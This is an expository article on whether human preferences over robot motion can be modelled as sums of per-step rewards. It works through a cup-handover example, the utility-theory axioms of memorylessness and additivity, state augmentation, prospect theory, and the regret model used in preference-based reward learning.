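# Additive and non-additive models of human preference over robot motion

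## What it means to score a movement by adding up its steps

A model of human preference over robot motion is a formula that predicts which of two movements a person will choose. Roboticists want such formulas because most people can tell that one way of handing over a cup is more pleasant than another, but few could express the difference as a number for a computer to maximise. So a researcher shows a person many pairs of movements, records the choices, and uses them to fit a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to what the robot does. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers call this procedure preference-based reinforcement learning.

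Nearly all of these models are additive. They score each moment of a movement independently and add up the scores. A non-additive model scores the movement in some other way, such as by its worst moment or how it ended.

Whether the sum is "right" can mean three different things. The first is whether adding up some set of numbers, one for each moment, can reproduce people's choices, and utility theory gives exact conditions for this. The second is whether the reward an engineer wrote for the task reproduces those choices when added up, which it can fail to do even if another reward succeeds. The third is whether a robot should maximise the sum, since a quantity that predicts choices well may still be a poor objective.

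### From single steps to a probability

Software handles motion as a chain of short steps. At each step the robot is in some state (where the arm, the cup and the person are, and how fast they move) and takes an action. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, and a short piece of one, of the kind people watch and compare, is a segment. Let r₁ be the per-step reward for the first step of a segment, r₂ for the second, and so on. The partial return of a segment σ with n steps is then

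R(σ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs another part, which turns two totals into a chance of choosing. The usual one is the logistic choice rule. For two segments σ and τ,

P(σ preferred to τ) = exp R(σ) / (exp R(σ) + exp R(τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ) − R(σ)))

The probability that a person prefers one movement to another depends only on the difference between their totals. It is 0.5 when the totals are equal, and for the movement with the higher total it rises to 0.73 with a lead of 1, 0.88 with a lead of 2 and 0.98 with a lead of 4. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and psychologists call it a case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

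Learning from comparisons predates 2017, but two papers from that year did much to shape its current form in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned driving preferences from choices between two continuous trajectories, selecting each pair to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and fitted neural networks to several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task. They used the choice formula above and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts the chance of a win. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes however large the difference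 in reward.

Five years later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all recent work, including both of these papers, assumed that preferences depend only on partial return. That has not changed much. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) say the standard formulation assumes that people tend to prefer the higher total. They observe that most methods follow this formulation closely and add only ways to use fewer comparisons or train the robot better.

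Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, apply the same sum to rankings of three to five items instead of pairs, for a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model ranks the items in place of a person. The formula adds rewards along a segment, but each ranked item is a single frame, so each total has exactly one term. Such data can't test whether adding rewards across steps is right. The learning algorithm adds them later, when it maximises total reward over a whole attempt at the task.

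### A robot hands over a cup

Suppose a robot arm passes a cup to a seated person in five steps, and someone has measured the person's discomfort at each step. The reward for each step is minus the discomfort. On path A, the arm stays a little too close throughout. On path B, it moves perfectly except for one lurch halfway. Path C has the same lurch at the very end.

| Path | Discomfort at each step | Total | Worst step | Average of worst and last step |
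|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Path B has a total discomfort of 8 and path A has a total of 10, so the logistic rule gives a probability of 0.88 that the person chooses B over A. B and C have the same total. The worst-moment rule, which scores a path by its single worst step, ranks A first and B and C tied for second. The last column uses the peak–end rule, from the psychology of remembered experience, which scores a path mainly by its most intense moment and its final one, with little weight on duration. This rule ranks A first, B second and C third.

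The logistic rule also works with those peak–end scores. It then gives a 0.88 probability of choosing A over B, compared with 0.12 under the additive model. The logistic rule and the sum are therefore separate assumptions, and a model can use either without the other.

A person who picks A over B every time, even though B has the lower total discomfort, may still be adding up steps. The discomfort figures were only a guess at the right per-step reward. Squaring them before adding gives totals of 20 for A and 64 for B, which predicts the choice. These choices therefore rule out the sum of the original figures, but not every sum of per-step rewards.

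A steady preference for B over C is a much more serious problem for an additive model, because the two paths contain the same five steps in a different order and any per-step reward gives them the same total. This depends on the steps being the same. On a physical arm, a lurch at the end happens with the cup in a different place, so the state is different, and a flexible reward function can assign a lower number to lurching there.

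### Departures from the plain sum

The smallest change to a plain sum is to weight each step by when it happens. Discounting is the familiar way to do this, and gives each step a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted total in its choice rule. Christiano and colleagues did not discount, and remarked that this could amount to modelling a person who does not care when things happen within a clip. They thought that discounting, or inferring a person's own discount function, would also be reasonable.

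In the handover, a discount factor of 0.9 gives costs of 8.2 for A, 6.5 for B and 5.2 for C. This breaks the tie between B and C in favour of C, the path with the bad ending. If people dislike bad endings, discounting moves the prediction in the wrong direction, and late steps need more weight instead. Counting the last step double gives 12 for A, 8 for B and 16 for C. Any such weighting can be written as an ordinary sum if the state includes the time step.

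Another departure adds terms for where the segment starts and where it stops. A state's value is the total reward that the best actions could still earn from it, and a segment that ends in a high-value state may look better than it would from its own rewards alone. If C leaves the arm jammed against the person's hand while B leaves it clear, B's end state has the higher value, which raises B's score above C's. Knox and colleagues build their regret model on this idea. For motion without chance events, the model scores a segment as the partial return plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. This score is still a sum over steps, because when each step is scored as its reward plus the change in state value across it, the values of the intermediate states cancel. If people choose this way, their choices would refute the model that sums only the task reward, but not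 additivity itself.

With a history-dependent reward, the score for a step can depend on what came before it. A mild discomfort scored as 2 might count for more if the arm has just startled the person. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the preceding four observations, and noted that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a reward model that takes the observation history as input and is trained on people's comparisons of full trajectories along qualities they can name in their own words.

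If the state includes the path's history, a sum over steps can reproduce so many scoring rules that the word "additive" perhaps loses its meaning. Suppose the penalty at each step is the amount by which discomfort exceeds its previous maximum. Path A then has penalties of 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and path B has 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. The totals, 2 and 8, are the worst-moment scores. The same method works for any rule that can also score an unfinished path, since the penalty at each step can be the change in the score so far. A claim that people's preferences are or are not additive therefore means little unless we know what the state contains. In what follows, a non-additive model is one whose score is not a sum over the states as described.

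The remaining departure is to combine the steps by some operation other than adding. The worst-moment and peak–end rules do this openly, while neural networks can do it without anyone pointing it out. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the plain sum in its background section, but its reward model averages learned features of the steps over the segment and then passes the average through further nonlinear layers. The result need not equal any sum of per-step rewards. Depending on training, the model could rank A above B or B above A, but it could not separate B from C, because an average ignores order. Hwang and colleagues also pool step features over time, in what they call an "additive design", but they score the pooled vector by its dot product with a fixed description of the task. A dot product distributes over a sum, so each step keeps its own contribution and the model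 stays additive.

Robot learning has used the peak–end rule more as an inspiration than as a formula. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites the rule to motivate its hypothesis that the perceived value of a robot's behaviour rises to a local peak and then falls until a person steps in to correct it. This hypothesis describes how value changes over time but does not specify how a person would combine those values into a judgement of the whole movement.

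### Adding over time and adding over features

In robotics papers, a "linear" reward is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable qualities of a movement such as speed or distance to an obstacle. *CRED* (2026) uses this form with the logistic rule. The term can mislead because a linear reward is not always a sum over time. Whether it is depends on how each feature is calculated over the movement.

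Bıyık's thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) first writes the reward of a trajectory as a sum over steps, then notes that the reward "does not have to be additive over time steps". Features may be any function of the whole path.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses a driving model that is a weighted sum of features but not a sum over time steps. Deviation from a target speed and heading both enter as means over time, which for drives of a fixed length are sums on a different scale. Distance travelled is the final position minus the initial one, which equals the sum of the progress made at each step. The closeness of the other car enters twice, once as a mean and once as a minimum over the whole drive. The minimum is not a sum of per-step values, so this feature alone makes the model non-additive over time.

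The reverse combination, in which a model is additive over time but not over features, is just as common. The neural network of Christiano and colleagues can make speed matter only when the robot is near a person, so speed and distance do not contribute separately. The model then adds the network's outputs along the clip. Evidence that people trade speed against distance in some complicated way therefore does not, by itself, show whether they judge a movement by adding up its moments.

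### Why clips of equal length cannot tell a sum from an average

Most studies compare segments of the same length, and Knox and colleagues assume this throughout. This hides the difference between totals and averages, which matters later. In the handover, average discomfort is 2 for A and 1.6 for B. The gap is now 0.4 instead of 2, so the logistic rule gives B a probability of only 0.60. But the scale of the reward is adjustable during fitting, and multiplying every per-step number by five turns the averages into the old totals and restores the probability of 0.88.

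The same holds for any fixed length n, because an average is the sum divided by n, and multiplying the reward by n cancels the division. Some versions of the choice rule include an explicit multiplier for how reliably people pick the better option, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient. Multiplying this coefficient by n instead works equally well. Penalising large weights during training may slightly favour one scale, but that effect is not evidence about the person.

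Adding and averaging can lead to different preferences when paths differ in length. Path D is a quicker version of A, with discomfort 2, 2, 2. Its total is 6 and A's is 10, so a person who adds nearly always takes D. The averages are equal, so a person who averages has no preference. Extending path B by one step with a discomfort of 1 raises its total from 8 to 9 but lowers its average from 1.6 to 1.5. A person who averages would see the extra, mildly unpleasant step as an improvement, but a person who adds would not.

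Comparisons between paths of equal length also can't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 3 to every per-step reward in the handover raises each step of path A from −2 to +1 and every five-step total by 15. The differences between totals stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Because this constant is undetermined, Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero. Adding a constant never changes how paths compare on average reward, but it can change how they compare on total reward if their lengths differ. With 3 added to each step, a robot that maximises the total and can decide when to finish earns more the longer it hovers beside the person with the cup.

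## What utility theory requires before a sum exists

Utility theory describes when numbers can represent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s with four axioms about lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of path A and a 10% chance of path C. Their theorem gives one number for each whole trajectory. Robot learning relies on the further assumption that this number is the sum of one number per step.

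In reinforcement learning, the general form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Researchers have since worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold, which are stronger than they look.

### A number for every whole path

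Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the four axioms to lotteries over trajectories. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the person prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L, M and N rank in that order, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
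- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

The proof constructs the utility function from a person's choices. Suppose the person ranks path A of the cup handover first, B second and C last. A gets a utility of 1 and C gets a utility of 0. By continuity, the person considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. If that gamble is a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7.

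This procedure does not depend on what happens inside the paths, so it would work equally well if A, B and C were three desserts. The worst-moment rule satisfies all four axioms, provided the person ranks lotteries by their average worst moment. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no reason to expect a per-step reward, and a robot that maximises a utility of this general kind may need to consider its entire past before each action.

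Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A value of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they give the same ranking. The same is true of the discomfort figures in the handover, so the important question is whether any per-step numbers can express the person's ranking.

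### From memorylessness to a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider three further axioms, each stricter than the one before.

| Axiom added to the first four | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole trajectory |
| Memorylessness | Each step adds a reward and rescales everything after it |
| Additivity | The sum of the per-step rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | A value for the end state minus a value for the start state |

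The memorylessness axiom is about what a person wants to happen next. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in some state, let L and M be lotteries over what could follow from there, and write τ·L for τ followed by L. The axiom is:

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M

How the robot reached the state therefore has no bearing on which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the first four if and only if the utility has the form

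u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where t is a single step, τ is whatever follows it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The empty trajectory has a utility of zero. The reasoning is short. Putting t in front of every lottery leaves their ranking unchanged, so u(t·L) and u(L) represent the same preferences over what can follow t. Utilities that represent the same preferences differ only in scale and zero point. So u(t·L) must be a constant, r(t), plus a positive multiple, m(t), of u(L).

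In ordinary discounting, m(t) is a constant below 1. The axiom also allows multipliers above 1. With m(t) = 1.2 throughout, the handover costs are 14.9 for path A, 11.5 for B and 16.6 for C. A person with these preferences minds a lurch at the end more than the same lurch halfway, and the preferences still satisfy memorylessness without adding the time step to the state.

Memorylessness makes planning much easier. Partway through a movement, the utility of the whole trajectory is a constant set by the past plus the utility still to come times a positive multiplier. Neither the constant nor the multiplier affects which future is best. If the long-run utilities converge, some optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) depends only on the current state.

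A plain sum needs the additivity axiom. Take any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, lotteries L and M that start there, any other lotteries N and K, and a probability p. Writing ≿ for "is at least as good as", the axiom is:

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

exactly when

p(τ₂·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1−p)K

Additivity means that if both lotteries have an equally likely branch that begins with the same history, replacing that history with another in both never changes which lottery is better. Memorylessness is the special case where τ₂ is empty and the other branches, N and K, are identical. Additivity is stronger because it also applies when N and K differ.

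The proof that additivity forces m(t) = 1 takes a few lines. Let τ be a continuation with a utility other than zero, and let ε be the empty trajectory. A fair coin toss between τ and nothing is the same lottery in whichever order we write it, so the person is indifferent (≈):

½τ + ½ε ≈ ½ε + ½τ

The first branch on each side begins with an empty history. Replace that history with the step t. By additivity the two sides still tie:

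½(t·τ) + ½ε ≈ ½t + ½τ

Now take utilities on both sides:

½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) = ½r(t) + ½u(τ)

The rewards cancel, which leaves m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so m(t) = 1. If everything that can follow t has zero utility, the multiplier has no effect and we can set it to 1 anyway.

The tie in the middle of this proof shows that a person who adds up steps must not care whether two events fall in the same trajectory or in different ones. On the left of the tie, t and τ happen together or not at all, while on the right exactly one of them happens.

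Additivity also constrains preferences that involve no gambles. If the first half of motion A is better than the first half of motion B, and A's second half is also better than B's, then A must be better than B. Memorylessness alone does not imply this.

Path-obliviousness goes further by requiring that only the start and end of a movement matter, so the utility of a trajectory is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this axiom suits chess but not gymnastics. Handing over a cup is closer to gymnastics, because the axiom would give equal utility to any two paths with the same start and end states, however roughly the arm moved in between.

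### Testing the axioms on the handover

Suppose a person judges the handover by its worst moment. From a calm start, they prefer a continuation that peaks at a discomfort of 3 to one that peaks at 5. But if an earlier step has already reached 8, the worst moment is 8 either way, and they are indifferent between the two. If the arm and cup are in the same state in both situations, this violates memorylessness, and no choice of rewards and multipliers can reproduce the rule.

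Under the peak–end rule, an earlier step can reverse the preference between two continuations. Suppose the first has discomforts of 5 and 1, and the second has discomforts of 2 and 2. Averaging the worst and last steps gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second is better. If a lurch of 8 precedes both, the averages become 4.5 and 5, and the first is better. Experimenters could test for this reversal with ordinary clips by showing the same two continuations with and without the lurch.

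Other preferences satisfy memorylessness but are not additive. Suppose spilling some of the drink is worth −4 and halves the value of whatever comes next, because the person can no longer fully enjoy it. Without the spill, the rest of the handover would be worth 6. Then r(t) = −4 and m(t) = 0.5, so the spill followed by the rest is worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1. The person still ranks possible continuations in the same order after a spill as before one, which is all that memorylessness requires.

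Additivity fails, however. The two lotteries from the proof are now:

- a half chance of the spill followed by the rest, and otherwise nothing: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5
- a half chance of the spill alone, and otherwise the rest without a spill: ½ × (−4) + ½ × 6 = 1

Under additivity these would tie at a value of 1 each, but this person prefers to keep the spill and the good part in separate trajectories. The example seems intuitively ordinary, because a bad moment often affects how people value what follows. A plain sum over these states cannot express this.

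### Other axioms for the same problem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replace memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It uses a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t, and requires for all lotteries L and M that

(1/(1+γ(t)))(t·L) + (γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))M ≈ (1/(1+γ(t)))(t·M) + (γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))L

This condition expresses, in terms of preferences alone, that putting t first shrinks the difference between L and M by a factor of γ(t). The spill satisfies it with γ(t) = 0.5, which makes the weights two thirds and one third. If L is the rest of the handover and M is nothing, both sides are worth −2/3.

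Together with the first four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to a utility of the form r(t) + γ(t)u(τ). Bowling and colleagues therefore count the spill preferences as consistent with the reward hypothesis, because they allow the "cumulative sum" to include discounts that vary from step to step. Requiring γ(t) = 1 for every t gives additivity. They also state that allowing any γ(t) ≥ 0 gives memorylessness, but their proof assumes γ(t) > 0. That assumption is necessary because if γ(t) = 0, the person stops caring about anything after t, which violates memorylessness unless the person was already indifferent between all continuations.

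The temporal γ-indifference axiom explains an earlier negative result. Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based only on the latest step can separate the acceptable policies from the rest. In one example, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states. Similarly, a person might accept a robot arm approaching from either side, provided it withdraws to the other. Whether withdrawing to the right is good then depends on the side from which the arm approached. If the state does not record that side, these preferences violate the axiom.

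The result also depends on how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the person always prefers the histories the first policy produces. Abel and Ho describe this assumption as one natural choice among several.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already used seven axioms to derive a reward with a multiplier. Those axioms apply to preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. Pitis avoids bare trajectories because it is unclear what a person who compares them is judging. If a robot arm narrowly misses someone's face, one rater may judge what happened and another what could have happened.

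Pitis's multiplier can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. The motivating example is an agent walking along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other options give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same problem arises for every fixed discount factor below 1.

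Yet for any such discount factor, Pitis proves that some reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right value for it. The errors are confined to suboptimal behaviour. This seriously limits robots that learn from comparisons, since people often compare two mediocre movements. A sum could identify the best movement and still mispredict most of their choices.

Economists studied additive utility long before it was applied to robot motion. Gérard Debreu and others considered outcomes with a fixed set of slots, such as consumption in each year. They assumed that any entry in one slot can be combined with any entry in another, which makes the set of outcomes a product space. If preferences over each group of slots do not depend on what fills the rest, then under some further conditions a sum of utilities, one per slot, represents the preferences.

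Trajectories do not form a product space, because each step has to start where the previous one ended. If the arm ends step three at the far end of the table, it cannot release the cup into someone's hand at step four. Many of the combinations that Debreu's approach relies on are impossible movements, and people have no preferences about them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore needed stronger axioms.

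Koopmans's stationarity condition (1960) resembles memorylessness. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, states it for streams of reward: putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change which is better. Jonsson combines it with other axioms for people who do not discount future rewards. Under one of these, swapping the rewards at two times makes no difference, so paths B and C tie. But axioms about reward streams assume that each step already has a numerical reward, and whether those numbers exist is the open question for a robot that learns from people.

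### Megiddo's argument that utility cannot be additive

Megiddo (2023) argues in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* that adding up utilities conflicts with von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. In the paper's example, a person chooses between $400 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. A cautious person may take the $400. If the utilities of repeated bets add up, that person must take the $400 in any number of rounds. But the coin toss pays $500 on average. Over 100 rounds, choosing it every time beats the guaranteed $40,000 about 97% of the time, and with more rounds the chance approaches certainty. Megiddo concludes that with enough rounds the person must switch to the coin toss, which contradicts additivity.

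The step about switching does not follow from the axioms. Suppose a person's utility for a total of x dollars is 1 − exp(−x/500). One certain $400 payment then has a utility of 0.55, and one coin toss has an expected utility of 0.43. Over n rounds, the expected utility is 1 − 0.449ⁿ with the certain payments and 1 − 0.568ⁿ with the coin tosses, so this person prefers the certain payments for every n. Long losing streaks become rarer as n grows, but never rare enough to make up for how much this person dislikes them.

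The same person still does not add up utilities. The utility of x dollars followed by y dollars is

u(x + y) = u(x) + exp(−x/500)u(y)

which is the memoryless form with a multiplier below 1. So Megiddo's conclusion holds for this person even though the argument from large numbers does not.

A second example from Megiddo is more convincing. The utility of a total of x dollars is ln(1 + x), and the person chooses twice between a certain $400 and a coin toss for $1,000. After receiving $400 in the first round, the person takes the certain $400 in the second. After winning $1,000, the person gambles, because another $400 adds 0.336 to utility while another coin toss adds 0.347 on average. Past winnings therefore change which option the person prefers. This breaks additivity, and it also breaks memorylessness unless the state includes those winnings.

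But Megiddo also points out that the utilities do add up if utility is linear in money, so "cannot be additive" is too strong. The examples show that when a person's utility for the total is curved, it is a mistake to work out the utility of a single bet and add copies of it, because the utility each bet adds depends on the others. The additivity axiom rules out this kind of dependence, so the examples do not conflict with the theorem that some preferences have additive utilities.

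Megiddo's own solution for bets made one after another keeps a running total of winnings. A new payment y after earlier winnings x has value u(x + y) − u(x), and these values add up to the utility of the final total.

### Adding the worst moment so far to the state

The worst-moment rule also becomes a sum if the state includes a running record of the highest discomfort so far, h, which starts at zero. As in the handover example, each step then adds only the amount by which its discomfort exceeds h.

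Including h in the state removes the violation of memorylessness without changing the person's preferences. After a lurch of 8, h is 8, and continuations that peak at 3 and at 5 add no penalty. After a calm start, h is 0, and the same continuations add penalties of 3 and 5. The axiom applies only to histories that end in the same state, and these two now end in different states.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this also works in environments with chance events. For any policy, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of the original score. The worst-moment rule needs one extra number in the state, the running maximum of discomfort. An average needs two, the total and the number of steps. The peak–end rule also needs two, which can be the worst and the latest discomfort.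 *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) uses the same running maximum in control theory.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough for a sum if the state contains the full history, because the reward for each step can be the utility after that step minus the utility before it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same subtraction to learned rewards, provided the learned representation distinguishes every partial trajectory. Storing the full history is rarely practical, though, because the state grows with the length of the movement.

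Pitis describes the least detailed state that makes preferences memoryless. Two histories map to the same new state if they end in the same physical state and the person would rank every possible future the same way after either one. There may be uncountably many of these new states. More recently, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, as a basis for reducing that history to a smaller state.

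The extra information affects what the robot should do. In an example from Nägele and colleagues, an agent tries to maximise the lower of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent can choose a safe action that gives 0, or a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The risky action is better after a first reward of 1, and the safe action is better after −1. An agent that remembers the first reward and chooses accordingly averages −0.15, compared with −0.2 for always choosing the risky action and −0.5 for always choosing the safe one.

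*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a similar example for an agent that wants the highest single reward. The agent has already received a reward of 6 and can choose an even gamble between 12 and 0 or one between 9 and 7. If it considers only future rewards, the second gamble is better, with an average of 8 against 6. If it also counts the 6 it has already received, the first is better, with an average maximum of 9 against 8.

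Learning with the larger state can be slow. Nägele and colleagues found that agents improved slowly at first in optimisation problems where only the best result so far was rewarded and trajectories lasted many hundreds of steps. This was probably because the agent rarely beat its previous best early on, so almost every reward was zero. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports a related difficulty for robots that aim to improve their worst few per cent of outcomes. Tracking the accumulated reward makes that objective manageable in principle, but the learning signal becomes sparse, and practitioners often resort to capping rewards or adjusting the level of risk during training.

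A robot that follows the worst-moment rule must also measure or estimate how uncomfortable the person has been so far whenever it is in use. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that any agent whose state includes past rewards must still be able to observe or estimate those rewards after training. An ordinary trained policy can hand over the cup without measuring discomfort.

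These drawbacks can be worth accepting. In a simulated lunar landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised one agent for its highest speed and another for the sum of its squared speeds. The first agent consistently achieved a better trade-off between its highest speed and the rest of the task. The comparison favours that agent because highest speed was the measure of success, but if people do judge motion by its worst moment, a sum of squared values is a poor substitute.

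### When people do not maximise expected utility

When preferences violate memorylessness or additivity, a larger state can fix the problem. But preferences that violate the first four axioms cannot be represented by an expected sum of rewards, however large the state, because any such sum is an expected utility.

Hard limits on risk cause such violations. Suppose a person wants the quickest handover whose chance of a spill is at most 10%. They prefer a slow handover with no risk to a fast one with a 20% risk. But they also prefer an equal chance of either handover to the slow one alone, because the mixture is quicker on average and its 10% risk is acceptable. This violates independence, which requires that mixing both options equally with the slow handover preserve their order. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can fall outside the reward hypothesis.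 A person who would accept no chance of injury, however small, in return for speed violates continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such strictly ranked objectives.

People also depart from expected utility in less deliberate ways. They tend to give rare events too much weight, and to feel losses more than gains of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory describes both tendencies by passing outcomes through a curve that is steeper for losses and replacing probabilities with decision weights. One common weighting formula is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ controls the distortion and is not a discount factor. At γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 8%.

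This can mislead a robot that assumes people maximize expected utility. Suppose a spill has a disutility of 4, and a person must choose between a 1% risk of a spill and a guaranteed discomfort with a disutility of 0.1. The expected disutility of the risk is 0.04. But if the person treats 1% as 8%, they weigh the risk at 0.32 and choose the discomfort. A robot that multiplies disutilities by true probabilities would infer from that choice that a spill has a disutility of more than 10.

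In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they ran each one 50 times in each scene to get a distribution of outcomes. Five features described each outcome, including the closest approach to a pedestrian, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared actions, some following expected utility and others prospect theory. The prospect theory users had either Tversky and Kahneman's published parameters, where losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, or stronger ones.

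Two learning algorithms fitted these comparisons with the logistic choice rule. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the feature weights and the prospect theory parameters together. Tung and colleagues measured how much value, by the simulated user's own preferences, each algorithm lost by choosing the wrong action in new scenes. For the risk-sensitive users, the prospect theory learner's losses fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected utility learner's losses stayed higher. For the other users, the prospect theory learner did worse because of its extra parameters.

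The simulation had no human participants, so it shows how harmful a mismatch would be, but not how often one occurs. Bowling and colleagues argue that irrational human behaviour does not refute the reward hypothesis, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. This is a reasonable defence of expected reward as a robot's objective, but it does not help a robot that must infer the objective from people's choices, since those choices contain the distortions. The usual comparison of two clips cannot reveal these distortions, because each clip shows one definite outcome and gives the person no probabilities to weigh.

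## What comparisons can reveal if people add, and if they do not

A robot that learns from comparisons observes only a person's choices, and different rewards can lead to the same choices. So even if the person judges a motion by adding up a reward for each step, unlimited comparisons may not reveal those rewards.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Knox and colleagues therefore ask only whether comparisons determine the best behaviour. They imagine a person who compares every pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times, and a robot that knows which formula the person uses but not the reward or the discount factor. The formula is identifiable if every combination of reward and discount factor that best fits the choices has the same optimal policies as the true combination. This tests how much information choices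 carry under each formula, but experiments are needed to find out whether people choose that way.

### Defining regret

The main alternative to partial return is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V(s) be the value of state s. If a step earns reward r and takes the robot from s to s′, its regret is

V(s) − (r + V(s′))

This is what the robot could have earned from s, minus what it can earn now that it has taken this step. Over a whole segment, the regrets add up to

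[V(s₀) − r₁ − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − r₂ − V(s₂)] + … + [V(sₙ₋₁) − rₙ − V(sₙ)]

The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

A segment made only of optimal steps has zero regret, and any other segment has positive regret. The regret model uses the logistic choice rule with minus the regret as the score.

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a cup ten steps away. In one two-step clip it moves towards the cup, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the additive model of the task reward predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the second has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that the person prefers the first clip with probability 0.98.

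Knox and colleagues give the example of a car near a brick wall. One clip shows the car speeding towards the wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that is about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher partial return. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and the first car can no longer stop by the end of its clip. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, while the second car's is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

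Knox and colleagues add that the escape greatly improves the car's state value, but with these numbers the value rises only from −1 to 0. For any optimal segment without chance events, the rise must equal the penalty incurred along the way. V is calculated for the best possible driver from that moment on, and that driver would escape with a scrape. Someone who sees the starting position as dire because most drivers would crash is using different values, so describing their preferences requires a different model.

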